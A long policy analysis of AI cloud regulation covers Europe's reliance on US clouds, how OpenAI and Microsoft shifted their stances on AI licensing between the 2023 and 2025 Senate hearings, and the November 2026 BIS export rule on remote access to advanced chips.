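Europe is the best place to look for customers who want to leave US clouds, because its politicians have encouraged them to for years. Yet European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each had 2 percent of the market.

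In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to reduce Europe's dependence on a few foreign providers, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The Commission wants European providers to have 30 percent of the market by 2035. But its own scenarios for their share range from 10 to 17 percent, as Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* points out. The scenarios may leave out the new law's effect, but even so, the Commission evidently doesn't expect many customers to move without a law.

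A law could move customers off US clouds whether or not they care about American rules. Members of the European Parliament want public bodies to buy more European cloud services, according to Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026). A new American duty to report foreign customers would give them another argument. Governments can also hold up American companies' datacenters abroad. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) found that opposition from citizens and governments had stalled some projects in Europe and Latin America. Still, the total number of cloud regions run by the six companies it tracks, five American companies and Alibaba, grew 7 percent in 2025, almost twice the rate of the year before.

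The German translation company DeepL shows how hard it can be to avoid American clouds. It had advertised that it processed customers' data on its own servers in Germany and Iceland, but in April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also use Amazon's cloud. In *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) suggest that DeepL did this because its multinational customers wanted the same fast service everywhere, Amazon's online marketplace offered an easy way to reach new buyers, and building more datacenters would have meant borrowing heavily before a planned stock market listing.

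DeepL is only one company, and most of these reasons concern running a finished model. A live voice translator needs servers near its users, but a developer can train a model on another continent and bring it back afterward. Customers who train models are therefore freer to leave than DeepL was, if they can get the chips elsewhere.

### Could foreign providers take the largest customers?

Advanced chips are scarce, which makes it hard for a large customer to switch. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were using the new capacity almost as fast, according to IT Masters Mag. At that rate, Amazon adds about 60,000 chips every ten days. A foreign provider would need 60,000 chips free at once, with fast connections between them, to win the Brazilian start-up's project.

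European providers are poorly placed to do this. In a proposal published by the Council of the EU, the Commission acknowledges that a shortage of datacenters forces European companies to send important work through foreign hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run more than 140 very large datacenters in Europe, according to Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market*.

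Chinese providers are the more serious competitors. Huawei was among the fastest-growing clouds outside the top three in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. But fast growth from a small base doesn't prove that Huawei has spare chips abroad. The market shares measure revenue, and much of Huawei's and Alibaba's revenue probably comes from China, where American companies have never led.

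Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that the newest Chinese chips nominally matched American ones in computing power but were hard to produce in quantity and used much more electricity. Anthropic had a reason to stress this gap because it wanted strict export controls, although the weakness of Chinese chipmakers also undercuts the claim that controls are urgent. Foreign clouds that buy Chinese chips also take a legal risk. On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned companies about using advanced Chinese chips, according to ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine.

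Glueck (2026), in *How we win*, answered that Chinese technology needs only to be "good enough". He wrote that Huawei won much of the world's market for mobile network equipment with low prices and state-backed financing, and that its customers then found it too expensive to switch back. Breaking Defense reports that critics fear the same result in AI, and compares it with the spread of Chinese drones after the United States limited its own drone exports.

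Both precedents show that a restriction can give a competitor a market if it can supply enough of a cheap substitute. Huawei could build network equipment in huge quantities, but China's weak point in AI chips is production. The precedents are therefore more useful as a warning about what might happen if Chinese factories catch up. As of late 2026, the evidence supports the third claim for ordinary servers and small AI jobs, which many foreign companies can host, but not for the largest training runs.

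### How large would the loss be?

Glueck wrote in 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent. That figure can't be right as a share of sales. The United States is by far the largest cloud market, and Britain and Germany are the largest in Europe, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*, and the rule set no country limit on any of the three. Glueck may have been counting countries instead of sales.

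In 2026 he made a similar claim about a bill to extend export controls to rented computing, saying it would shut American companies out of 30 to 45 percent of the world market. He gave no source. Customers spent $558 billion on cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2026, so even 30 percent would be about $167 billion. Alibaba's 4 percent share is worth about $22 billion, so foreign providers would need to add more than seven times Alibaba's business to take all $167 billion.

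When chips are scarce, a provider with a waiting list also loses very little revenue if a customer like the Brazilian start-up leaves, because it can rent the chips to someone else, perhaps within days. If chip supply caught up with demand, those chips would stand idle.

Influence is harder to replace. Harithas expected countries facing American limits to drift away slowly, much as Western governments had tried to reduce their dependence on China. He also thought the AI Diffusion Rule would push them toward open models, whose weights it did not control. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were already offering such models. Such a drift might not appear in market shares for years, so the 2026 figures can't rule it out.

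No one has measured the security gain either. NSTAC had seen no rigorous study of identity checks, and the benefit of reporting large training runs depends on whether officials would notice a dangerous one and act in time. Both the fourth claim, that the losses outweigh the gains, and its opposite are therefore unproven.

A narrow rule would need less proof because it would give fewer customers a reason to leave. Glueck came close to proposing one in his January 2025 post. He argued that datacenters big enough to train frontier models use too much electricity to hide. He wanted the government to find out who controls them and who their customers are, then limit regulation to those cases. For cloud providers, this would mean identity checks and reports for a small number of very large customers, who could easily afford the checks and would have the most trouble finding foreign chips.

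## How companies changed position after the 2025 change of administration

On May 8, 2025, after the Trump administration said it planned to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft testified before the Senate again. Both had called for AI licensing in 2023. This time neither did, and both agreed with a senator who attacked the idea of prior government approval for AI. But Smith still wanted security standards for foreign datacenters that receive advanced American chips, so Microsoft kept more of its old position than OpenAI did.

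Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator, who runs the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave, testified alongside them. The full exchange is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

### Prior approval of AI models

Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, praised the light regulation of the early internet and complained that many in the AI industry had "foolishly" supported government testing and guidance. Later he asked how harmful it would be to copy the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous."

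Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted Altman's answer to Cruz with his support for licensing two years earlier. Cruz's wording made the reversal more likely, because he asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general, while Altman had proposed licensing powerful models. Altman could have pointed out this difference in his answer but didn't.

He said AI depends on computing, algorithms and data, and that American developers would fall behind if rules held them back on any of the three. That is an argument against limits on training data or on building datacenters. It has little to do with licensing, because requiring a license to release a finished model would mainly cause delay.

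When Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe, Altman said OpenAI's staff joke that each new product is "not available in the EU", because a long process there comes before release and leaves users months behind. The wait hurts those users, but Altman didn't name the law that causes it. Senator Cynthia Lummis blamed the EU's data protection law, which does not license AI models, so the European example is weak evidence against licensing.

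Altman still supported some regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. After Senator Amy Klobuchar described her bill on the riskiest uses of AI, he agreed with her that regulation should depend on risk. This position was closer to what IBM had wanted in 2023 than to his own proposal that year.

Altman also supported outside testing, as long as it was voluntary. In written answers after the hearing, OpenAI praised its partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models by agreement with their developers. The institute could warn a company about a danger but couldn't stop the release. The agency Altman proposed in 2023 could have revoked the license of a developer that ignored a warning.

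Schatz asked in writing whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House. OpenAI replied that it "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI, but did not explicitly reaffirm the commitments. It may only have wanted to avoid praising a Biden program. Asked about a different set of promises, made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI said it remained committed to fulfilling them.

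### Microsoft on approval and review

Su and Smith agreed with Altman about prior approval. Smith said Congress must be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation. Intrator complained about a patchwork of regulations but did not say whether he opposed a single federal approval process.

Smith's 2025 answer contradicts his 2023 testimony, because the "license to deploy" he described then was a preapproval requirement. He did not explain why he had changed his mind.

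Smith may not have given up the idea entirely. At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period" for state AI regulation, or some other way for federal law to override the states. Smith replied that the federal government should be able to lead, especially on "product safety and pre-release reviews". An agency that could test a model and publish its concerns, but not block the model, would be consistent with both of Smith's answers. He didn't say whether he meant this.

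Smith said Microsoft and OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board that decided whether an OpenAI model was safe to deploy. A second board, inside Microsoft, then reviewed the company's own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and teams of testers attacked their features before release. These steps resemble the checks in Microsoft's 2023 licensing plan, but no regulator oversees them. Both companies profit when a model is released, so their joint board can't provide the independent judgment that a licensing agency would.

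### Permits instead of licenses

Microsoft's 2023 policy paper proposed rules for applications, models and datacenters. In *Winning the AI race* in 2025, Smith mostly asked for government support. He wanted faster permits and a better electrical grid for datacenters, more public data for training models, and education to help people use AI at work. He estimated that the country would need half a million new electricians over the next decade. He did not mention licenses for AI models or datacenters in his prepared statement or at the hearing.

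Smith's complaints about permits are also a practical argument against the datacenter license he once wanted. He told senators that state and local permits for a datacenter usually take six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit often takes 18 to 24 months. CoreWeave said that training performance had risen fourfold between two generations of Nvidia chips about two years apart. At that pace, an operator that waited 18 months for permission would lose about three-quarters of the time before the next generation arrived.

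A licensing agency could avoid most of this delay by reviewing an operator's plans during construction or by issuing one license for all the operator's sites. Microsoft's 2023 paper set no deadline for the agency's decision, though a company that had waited two years for a wetlands permit would have good reason to want one.

### Secure datacenters as a condition for chips

Smith still wanted standards for datacenters abroad. Cruz asked all four witnesses what should replace the AI Diffusion Rule, which Microsoft had criticized in February for its limits on chip numbers. Smith said the government should remove those limits and allow even the most advanced chips to go to datacenters that a "trusted provider" runs. The provider would have to:

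- meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity
- prevent anyone from diverting the chips
- keep the Chinese military from using the chips or advanced models
- prohibit certain uses, such as creating a biological or nuclear weapon.

These conditions preserve much of the datacenter license that Microsoft proposed in 2023. The provider would have to verify its customers well enough to recognize the Chinese military, and refuse to serve it. But Smith didn't suggest that providers report large training runs, an idea he had already dropped by September 2023.

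The new conditions would also cover fewer datacenters. Suppose an American provider offers the Brazilian start-up 60,000 chips in São Paulo. To export the chips, the provider must secure the site and make sure the start-up isn't working for the Chinese military. If the start-up rents the same number in Iowa, the provider has exported nothing, so the conditions would not normally apply. Smith said providers should keep the Chinese military out "regardless of the country" where the datacenter is, but an export rule for chips is a poor way to do that inside the United States.

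He did not say who would decide whether a provider was trusted. If BIS decided, the scheme would be similar to the validated status in the AI Diffusion Rule, but without limits on the number of chips. If providers could certify themselves, it would be much weaker. Microsoft could expect to qualify either way, but a less established AI cloud would need to know what it had to prove.

By July, Smith was suggesting that the United States expand or copy the agreement that the Trump administration had announced with the United Arab Emirates in May, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). He also warned against new export controls that could keep American companies from becoming the leading exporters of AI services. Individual deals suit Microsoft better than they suit small providers, because Microsoft had already worked with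 both governments over G42.

OpenAI also accepted some duties abroad. Through its new program, OpenAI for Countries, it offered to help foreign governments build datacenters if they invested in American ones. Schatz asked in writing what the UAE would have to do for OpenAI to reconsider working with it. OpenAI did not name a specific act, but said that foreign governments would have to follow its usage policies and that the partnerships could succeed only under American security standards. A government that broke those policies would presumably risk losing OpenAI's services, though OpenAI did not say so.

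### What the other witnesses wanted from export rules

Altman and Su both applauded the plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Reuters' *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*, but neither asked for an end to export controls. Altman said the aim should be "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion". He said OpenAI intended to keep its largest datacenters, its training and its core research in the United States, and to work with partners abroad to build datacenters for running finished models. The AI Diffusion Rule had made a similar distinction, with stricter conditions for training the largest closed models abroad than for running them, but OpenAI could change its own plans without anyone's approval.

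AMD chief executive Lisa Su wanted export rules that were simple to follow and enforce. A month earlier, Reuters reports, the Trump administration had imposed new license requirements on sales to China of chips that AMD and Nvidia had designed to get around previous restrictions. The administration had lost interest in licensing AI models but was still adding export license requirements for chips.

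Su also repeated the argument that Nvidia's William Dally had made in 2023. She said that countries that couldn't get American chips would adopt less advanced alternatives, which would improve with use. She added that China could "get a lot done" without the best chips, but she accepted that national security required some limits. Cruz said Nvidia took a bolder position, that American chips should be everywhere, even in China.

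CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator complained that companies had too little opportunity to help shape the AI Diffusion Rule. In his written statement, he asked for close coordination with allies and for controls aimed at the technologies, companies and countries that pose a demonstrable threat. Targeted controls would protect CoreWeave's foreign business better than country limits would, but officials would have to identify dangerous customers who buy through resellers and front companies.

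Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to use chip exports to help American cloud companies. In her example, Malaysia would certify that it was not diverting chips to China, the United States would check this, and American cloud companies would get access to the Malaysian market. Intrator agreed that the companies should have access. This kind of export control is more attractive to a cloud provider than a limit on chips, because the host country accepts conditions and the provider gains customers.

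### CoreWeave's position as a provider

No specialist AI cloud had testified at the two 2023 hearings. CoreWeave was still small then, with more than 17,000 GPUs in three datacenters. By the end of 2024 it had more than 250,000 in 32. Intrator asked for predictable rules that were the same nationwide, and said that uncertainty hurt newer companies like his more than others.

He worried mainly that CoreWeave might spend heavily on a datacenter and then find its investment "trapped" in a state whose regulations prevented full use of it. A federal datacenter license could remove the differences between state regulations, but it would create a similar risk if the operator could lose the license after buying the chips. A regulator could reduce that risk by giving operators time to fix problems before it withdrew a license.

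CoreWeave's finances also show how hard it would be for some providers to act against a customer. Its multiyear agreement to supply OpenAI with computing was worth nearly $12 billion, more than six times its total 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion. A provider that depends so heavily on one customer would hesitate to cut it off or to send regulators an unflattering report. Clear duties would help, because CoreWeave could tell OpenAI that it had no choice. A rule that let each provider decide when to refuse a customer would be much easier to avoid.

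### The March 2025 submissions

Companies had sent the new administration their requests two months before the hearing, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reports that the office received thousands of responses and that export controls and infrastructure investment were among the common subjects. Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that responded.

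Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports that Google asked for "balanced export controls", federal investment in AI and a federal law that would override state AI laws. Almost any company could support balanced controls, so the phrase doesn't show which duties Google would accept as a cloud provider. Google had not taken a clear position on datacenter licensing in 2023 either.

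OpenAI matched its language to the new administration. Lehane (2025), who signed its submission, began by quoting President Trump's order on sustaining America's "global dominance" in AI. Anthropic defended the framework of the AI Diffusion Rule, although Biden's officials had written it and Republicans such as Cruz opposed it.

### Why the companies changed

Politics explains a large part of the change. Axios (2025) described a dramatic shift in Congress toward little or no regulation. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger thezvi, includes a guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". At the hearing, Altman said Cruz's opening remarks had inspired him, and he set aside his script to tell a story about growing up with the internet.

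Party control only partly explains the change in Congress. Schatz said he didn't think anyone on the Democratic side was proposing European-style preapproval, and Cruz and Cantwell had jointly urged the Biden administration not to adopt the AI Diffusion Rule. Support for licensing had also been bipartisan in 2023, when a Democrat and a Republican wrote the Senate framework.

The comparison between the two hearings is also imperfect. In 2023, Altman and Smith spoke to a Judiciary subcommittee whose leaders were interested in licensing. In 2025, they spoke to a committee whose chairman opposed it, at a hearing that Fortune described as all about the geopolitical stakes of AI, so they were answering different questions. But Smith could still have included datacenter licensing in his written statement, as he had in September 2023.

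Politics doesn't explain every position. Anthropic defended an unpopular rule. Oracle attacked the AI Diffusion Rule under Biden and a bill on rented computing under Trump.

OpenAI's business had changed as well. In 2023 it trained its models on Microsoft's machines, so a datacenter license would have applied mostly to Microsoft. By May 2025 OpenAI was building datacenters through Stargate, a $500 billion project with Oracle and SoftBank, and was choosing new sites. It also planned to release an open model that summer for anyone to download, which would be hard to do under a license that allowed models to run only in approved datacenters.

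Microsoft's interests had changed less. It was already a hyperscaler in 2023 and could afford a datacenter license. But it was now spending more than $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure and building in more than 40 countries. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns Trump against ‘strategic misstep’ in AI race* (2025) reports that in 2024 Microsoft pledged over $35 billion for AI and datacenters in 14 countries. Smith argued that the country whose technology spread first would probably win the AI race. On that view, slow licensing would lose Microsoft foreign customers as well as time. Microsoft also needed the administration's permission to send chips to some of the countries where it was building, which gave it a reason to avoid proposals the administration disliked.

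Companies criticized particular features of the AI Diffusion Rule rather than licensing in general. Smith objected to its limits on chip numbers, Su to its complexity and Intrator to the lack of consultation. A licensing scheme could avoid all three problems. The United States had never licensed AI models or datacenters, so the companies had no direct experience of whether such licenses worked.

The least convincing explanation for the shift is that the companies changed their view of AI's dangers. Altman told senators that OpenAI expected to reach artificial general intelligence during Trump's term, loosely defining it as a system that works at human level in many fields. He still called for "humility and some caution", and Smith still worried about biological and nuclear weapons. If anything, they expected more powerful AI sooner than they had in 2023, which should have strengthened the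 case for licensing.

Altman explained the change by telling Schatz that the more he had learned about "how the world works", the more he worried that policy could go too far. This concern is sensible and compatible with believing that AI is dangerous. But he gave senators no example of an approval system that had failed for the reasons he feared, and his new view was also more convenient for OpenAI.

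### Positions before and after

The table compares each company's position before and after January 20, 2025, when Trump took office.

| Company | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, on models | Wanted licenses for highly capable models, mostly to deploy them | Warned against preapproval; wanted a federal lead on pre-release reviews | Stopped asking for licenses |
| Microsoft, on datacenters | Wanted licensed datacenters with security standards and customer checks | Wanted similar standards for datacenters abroad that receive advanced chips | Kept the security role, mainly for exports |
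| OpenAI | Wanted an agency to license powerful models | Called prior approval "disastrous"; supported voluntary testing | Reversed |
| Google | Signed the 2023 commitments; no clear position on licensing | Wanted balanced export controls and a federal law to override state AI laws | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Signed the 2023 commitments; no clear position on licensing | Supported the framework of the AI Diffusion Rule and action against smuggling | Unclear on licensing |
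| Nvidia | Doubted that governments could control AI development; wanted open markets | Wanted American chips everywhere, even in China, according to Cruz | Little |
| Oracle | Opposed the AI Diffusion Rule | Opposed a 2026 bill on rented computing | Little |
| AMD | Did not testify at the 2023 hearings | Opposed prior approval; accepted some export limits | No earlier testimony to compare |
| CoreWeave | Did not testify at the 2023 hearings | Wanted uniform national rules and narrowly aimed export controls | No earlier testimony to compare |

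## Controls on renting chips remotely, 2024 to November 2026

After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a Chinese company still could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips without a license, but it could apparently rent them in another country. An interim BIS rule intended to close this gap took effect on November 19, 2026. Under the rule, chip sellers must find out who uses the foreign datacenters they supply, and those datacenters need a license to rent more than a modest amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

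### Renting what they could not buy

American companies have typically needed a BIS license to sell advanced chips to China since October 2022, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). But BIS did not count renting them out remotely as an export. It had advised that a company providing computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had held this view for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, so it long predates the training of large AI models on rented chips.

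Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, while others stayed put and served Chinese customers over the internet. The think tank Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026). If that is right, controls that cover only shipping miss a large part of China's supply.

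The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with facilities in Malaysia, shows how hard it can be to tell remote rental from smuggling. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed told NPR that its business is lawful. An inspector who finds the chips still in Malaysia can rule out smuggling but can't tell from that who is using them.

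### The warning of May 2025

BIS first warned providers when it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS would treat it as a red flag if a seller supplied advanced chips to a cloud provider that would use them to train models for a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS's concern is that the models might help build weapons of mass destruction or serve military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List.

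The warning did not affect most commercial training. A seller who investigated the red flag and found that the Chinese customer was building a shopping assistant could go ahead. But both the seller and the cloud provider would have to rely on what the customer told them.

Since November 2023, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed a license to receive advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of that requirement to another section of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains, and some companies wondered whether the requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing that rule. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

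### Bills to regulate renting

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, argued that "physical export controls" do not apply to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). His Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House passed a first version in 2024 and a second, by 369 votes to 22, on January 12, 2026.

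The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a power without specifying exactly how to use it, so cloud providers could not tell what the bill would cost them. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, told companies to expect more customer verification and more records of individual transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, also expected customer checks and interpreted the bill as covering chips hosted in the United States.

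American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warned that the first version of the bill would probably limit American innovation as well as foreign adversaries. The bill itself would not bar any customer, so any such effect would depend on how broadly BIS used its new power.

The administration was meanwhile loosening its controls on selling advanced chips to China. The White House had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025. Three days after the House voted to restrict renting advanced chips, BIS published the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which requires recipients in China to check their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

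Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons backed a Senate version of Lawler's bill, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027, perhaps as part of the annual defense bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Cloud Security Act of June 2026 relied on voluntary reporting, which could help providers that already want to tell the government about suspicious customers but would do little about providers that prefer to keep those customers' business.

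### The rule of November 2026

In an unusual credit, BIS (2026) described its rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The politics had also changed quickly. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the announcement, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

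The main provision is a new section, 744.24, of the Export Administration Regulations. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to a datacenter if it knows that the datacenter provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS will decide on applications case by case.

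An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A datacenter can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to covered companies without a license. It takes fewer of Nvidia's newer chips to reach the limit: 334 B200s or 223 B300s, by National Law Review's estimates.

This is a very low limit compared with earlier thresholds for AI training. It takes 60,000 H100s about 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so 758 of them would need more than 19 years. The AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a license. But that rule's limit applied to nearly everyone outside the embargoed countries, while the new one counts only what covered companies use, so a datacenter with 50,000 chips and no covered customers stays below it.

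The rule also covers all work done on the chips, with one exception. A datacenter may rent chips to a Chinese company for a system used only to rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as one that picks the next video on a social media site, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception is hard to police because the same chips can train a chatbot.

### Linked datacenters

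BIS adds up the computing power that covered companies use across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole and can be linked digitally. For example, if a hyperscaler rents 500 H100s in Singapore to one Chinese company and 300 in Tokyo to another, neither site reaches the limit. Together they provide about 12.7 million TPP, so the hyperscaler would need a license if the sites are linked.

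This definition matters most to the largest providers, whose datacenters often work together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to covered customers from the rest. A provider could do this legitimately to keep its records simple, or it could try to evade the rule by setting up several unconnected sites with 700 H100s each.

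A Chinese developer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could run finished models or train many smaller ones.

### Knowing the customer's customer

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wants to buy 1,000 more H100s. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the cloud company's customer checks, including whether people or companies in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. The seller must be able to show BIS this information and can't simply say that it doesn't know who will rent the chips.

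If the cloud company can't or won't answer, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or get a license before it ships the chips. A cloud company that wants to protect its customers' privacy may therefore lose its supply of chips without breaking any rule.

The ownership check is broader than the license requirement. If the investment fund that owns 30 percent of the Brazilian start-up were Chinese, the check should reveal it. But the start-up's headquarters would still be in Brazil, and a minority owner is not normally an ultimate parent, so the stake alone should not make the start-up a covered company. BIS wanted the broader check to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

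The check also has to cover more than the direct customer. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule covers access through an intermediary, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a reseller in Singapore. The reseller knows who that company is, while Nvidia might be three contracts removed from it. The check is vulnerable to false answers because each company in the chain relies on what the next one tells it.

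### Chips already installed

A datacenter may take on a Chinese customer years after buying its chips. BIS deals with this by treating a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs authorization even though the chips don't move. The requirement applies to whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them.

Datacenters that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS did not define "significant" or identify the prohibition that the license would lift. An operator renting 600 H100s to Chinese customers would probably assume that it is safe, because BIS seems to have had the 12 million TPP limit in mind.

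### Datacenters in the United States

As written, the new section does not cover datacenters in the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, which do not include sending a chip from an American factory to a datacenter in Iowa. BIS also refers to "the foreign data center" when it describes the customer checks. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States.

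So a provider might need a license to rent a Chinese company 758 H100s in Malaysia, but not 60,000 in Iowa, unless another restriction applied. This has some logic, because American investigators can inspect the Iowa site and serve its operator with a court order, and China can't seize the chips. But these advantages help only if officials know whom to investigate, and the 2026 rule doesn't require the provider in Iowa to report the training of a large enough model, as the abandoned 2024 Commerce proposal would have.

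This gap also changes the argument about customer diversion. The rule would still apply to a Chinese company that moved from a Malaysian datacenter to a French provider with American chips. To avoid the rule, the company could move to a provider that uses Chinese chips or to an American datacenter. The rule could therefore send some customers to the United States, although few Chinese developers may want to train their best models where American courts can demand the records.

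### American companies in five countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of chip diversion higher there. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The reports list the companies involved and their parents, the destination, any further end users, and the type and number of chips.

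If a Brazilian cloud company and an American hyperscaler both wanted to install 60,000 H100s in São Paulo for the Brazilian start-up, the Brazilian company would have to wait for a license, while the hyperscaler's supplier could ship the chips and report them. This would give the hyperscaler a large advantage, especially if licenses took months. In 2025, Brad Smith of Microsoft asked the United States to favor "trusted" providers. The exemption comes close to that, but it depends on where a company has its headquarters and does not require the security standards Smith proposed.

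The hyperscaler is exempt only from the country requirement. If it rents more than 12 million TPP in São Paulo to Chinese companies, it still needs a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the UAE, where Microsoft works with G42, has its own license requirement, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities.

### Did a 2023 rule already cover renting?

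BIS claims some of this renting was illegal all along. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this includes chips for a datacenter where such a company is the only remote user or uses more than half the computing power. It tells companies that broke the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

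This test does not depend on the size of the datacenter. A Malaysian site with 1,000 chips that rents 600 to a Chinese company would fail, while a site with 100,000 chips that rents 40,000 to Chinese companies would pass, even though it would be far above the new limit.

BIS's reading is plausible when someone builds a datacenter for a single Chinese tenant, since the chips are in an ordinary sense "for" that tenant. It is much less convincing when a provider sells to anyone and its largest customers turn out to be Chinese. BIS did not say in the 2023 rule that "for an entity" included computing as a service, and its older advice suggested the opposite. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". A company that BIS tried to punish for 2024 rentals would have a good argument that it had no fair warning.

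BIS may also lack the power to issue parts of the new rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. BIS could answer that the bill would only have clarified a power it already had. It could also say that it is regulating the use of exported chips, as export controls often do, and not the rental service. That argument is strong when a seller ships new chips to a datacenter with Chinese customers, but weaker when a foreign operator rents out chips it has owned for years.

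### What Nvidia and the cloud companies stand to lose

Nvidia had started to restrict its customers before the rule appeared. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, and quotes the reaction that this "will definitely hurt business". That threshold resembles BIS's test for the 2023 rule, but meeting it doesn't protect a company under the new rule. A cloud company with 10,000 H100s could earn 49 percent of its revenue from China by renting 4,900 of them to customers there, more than six times the new limit.

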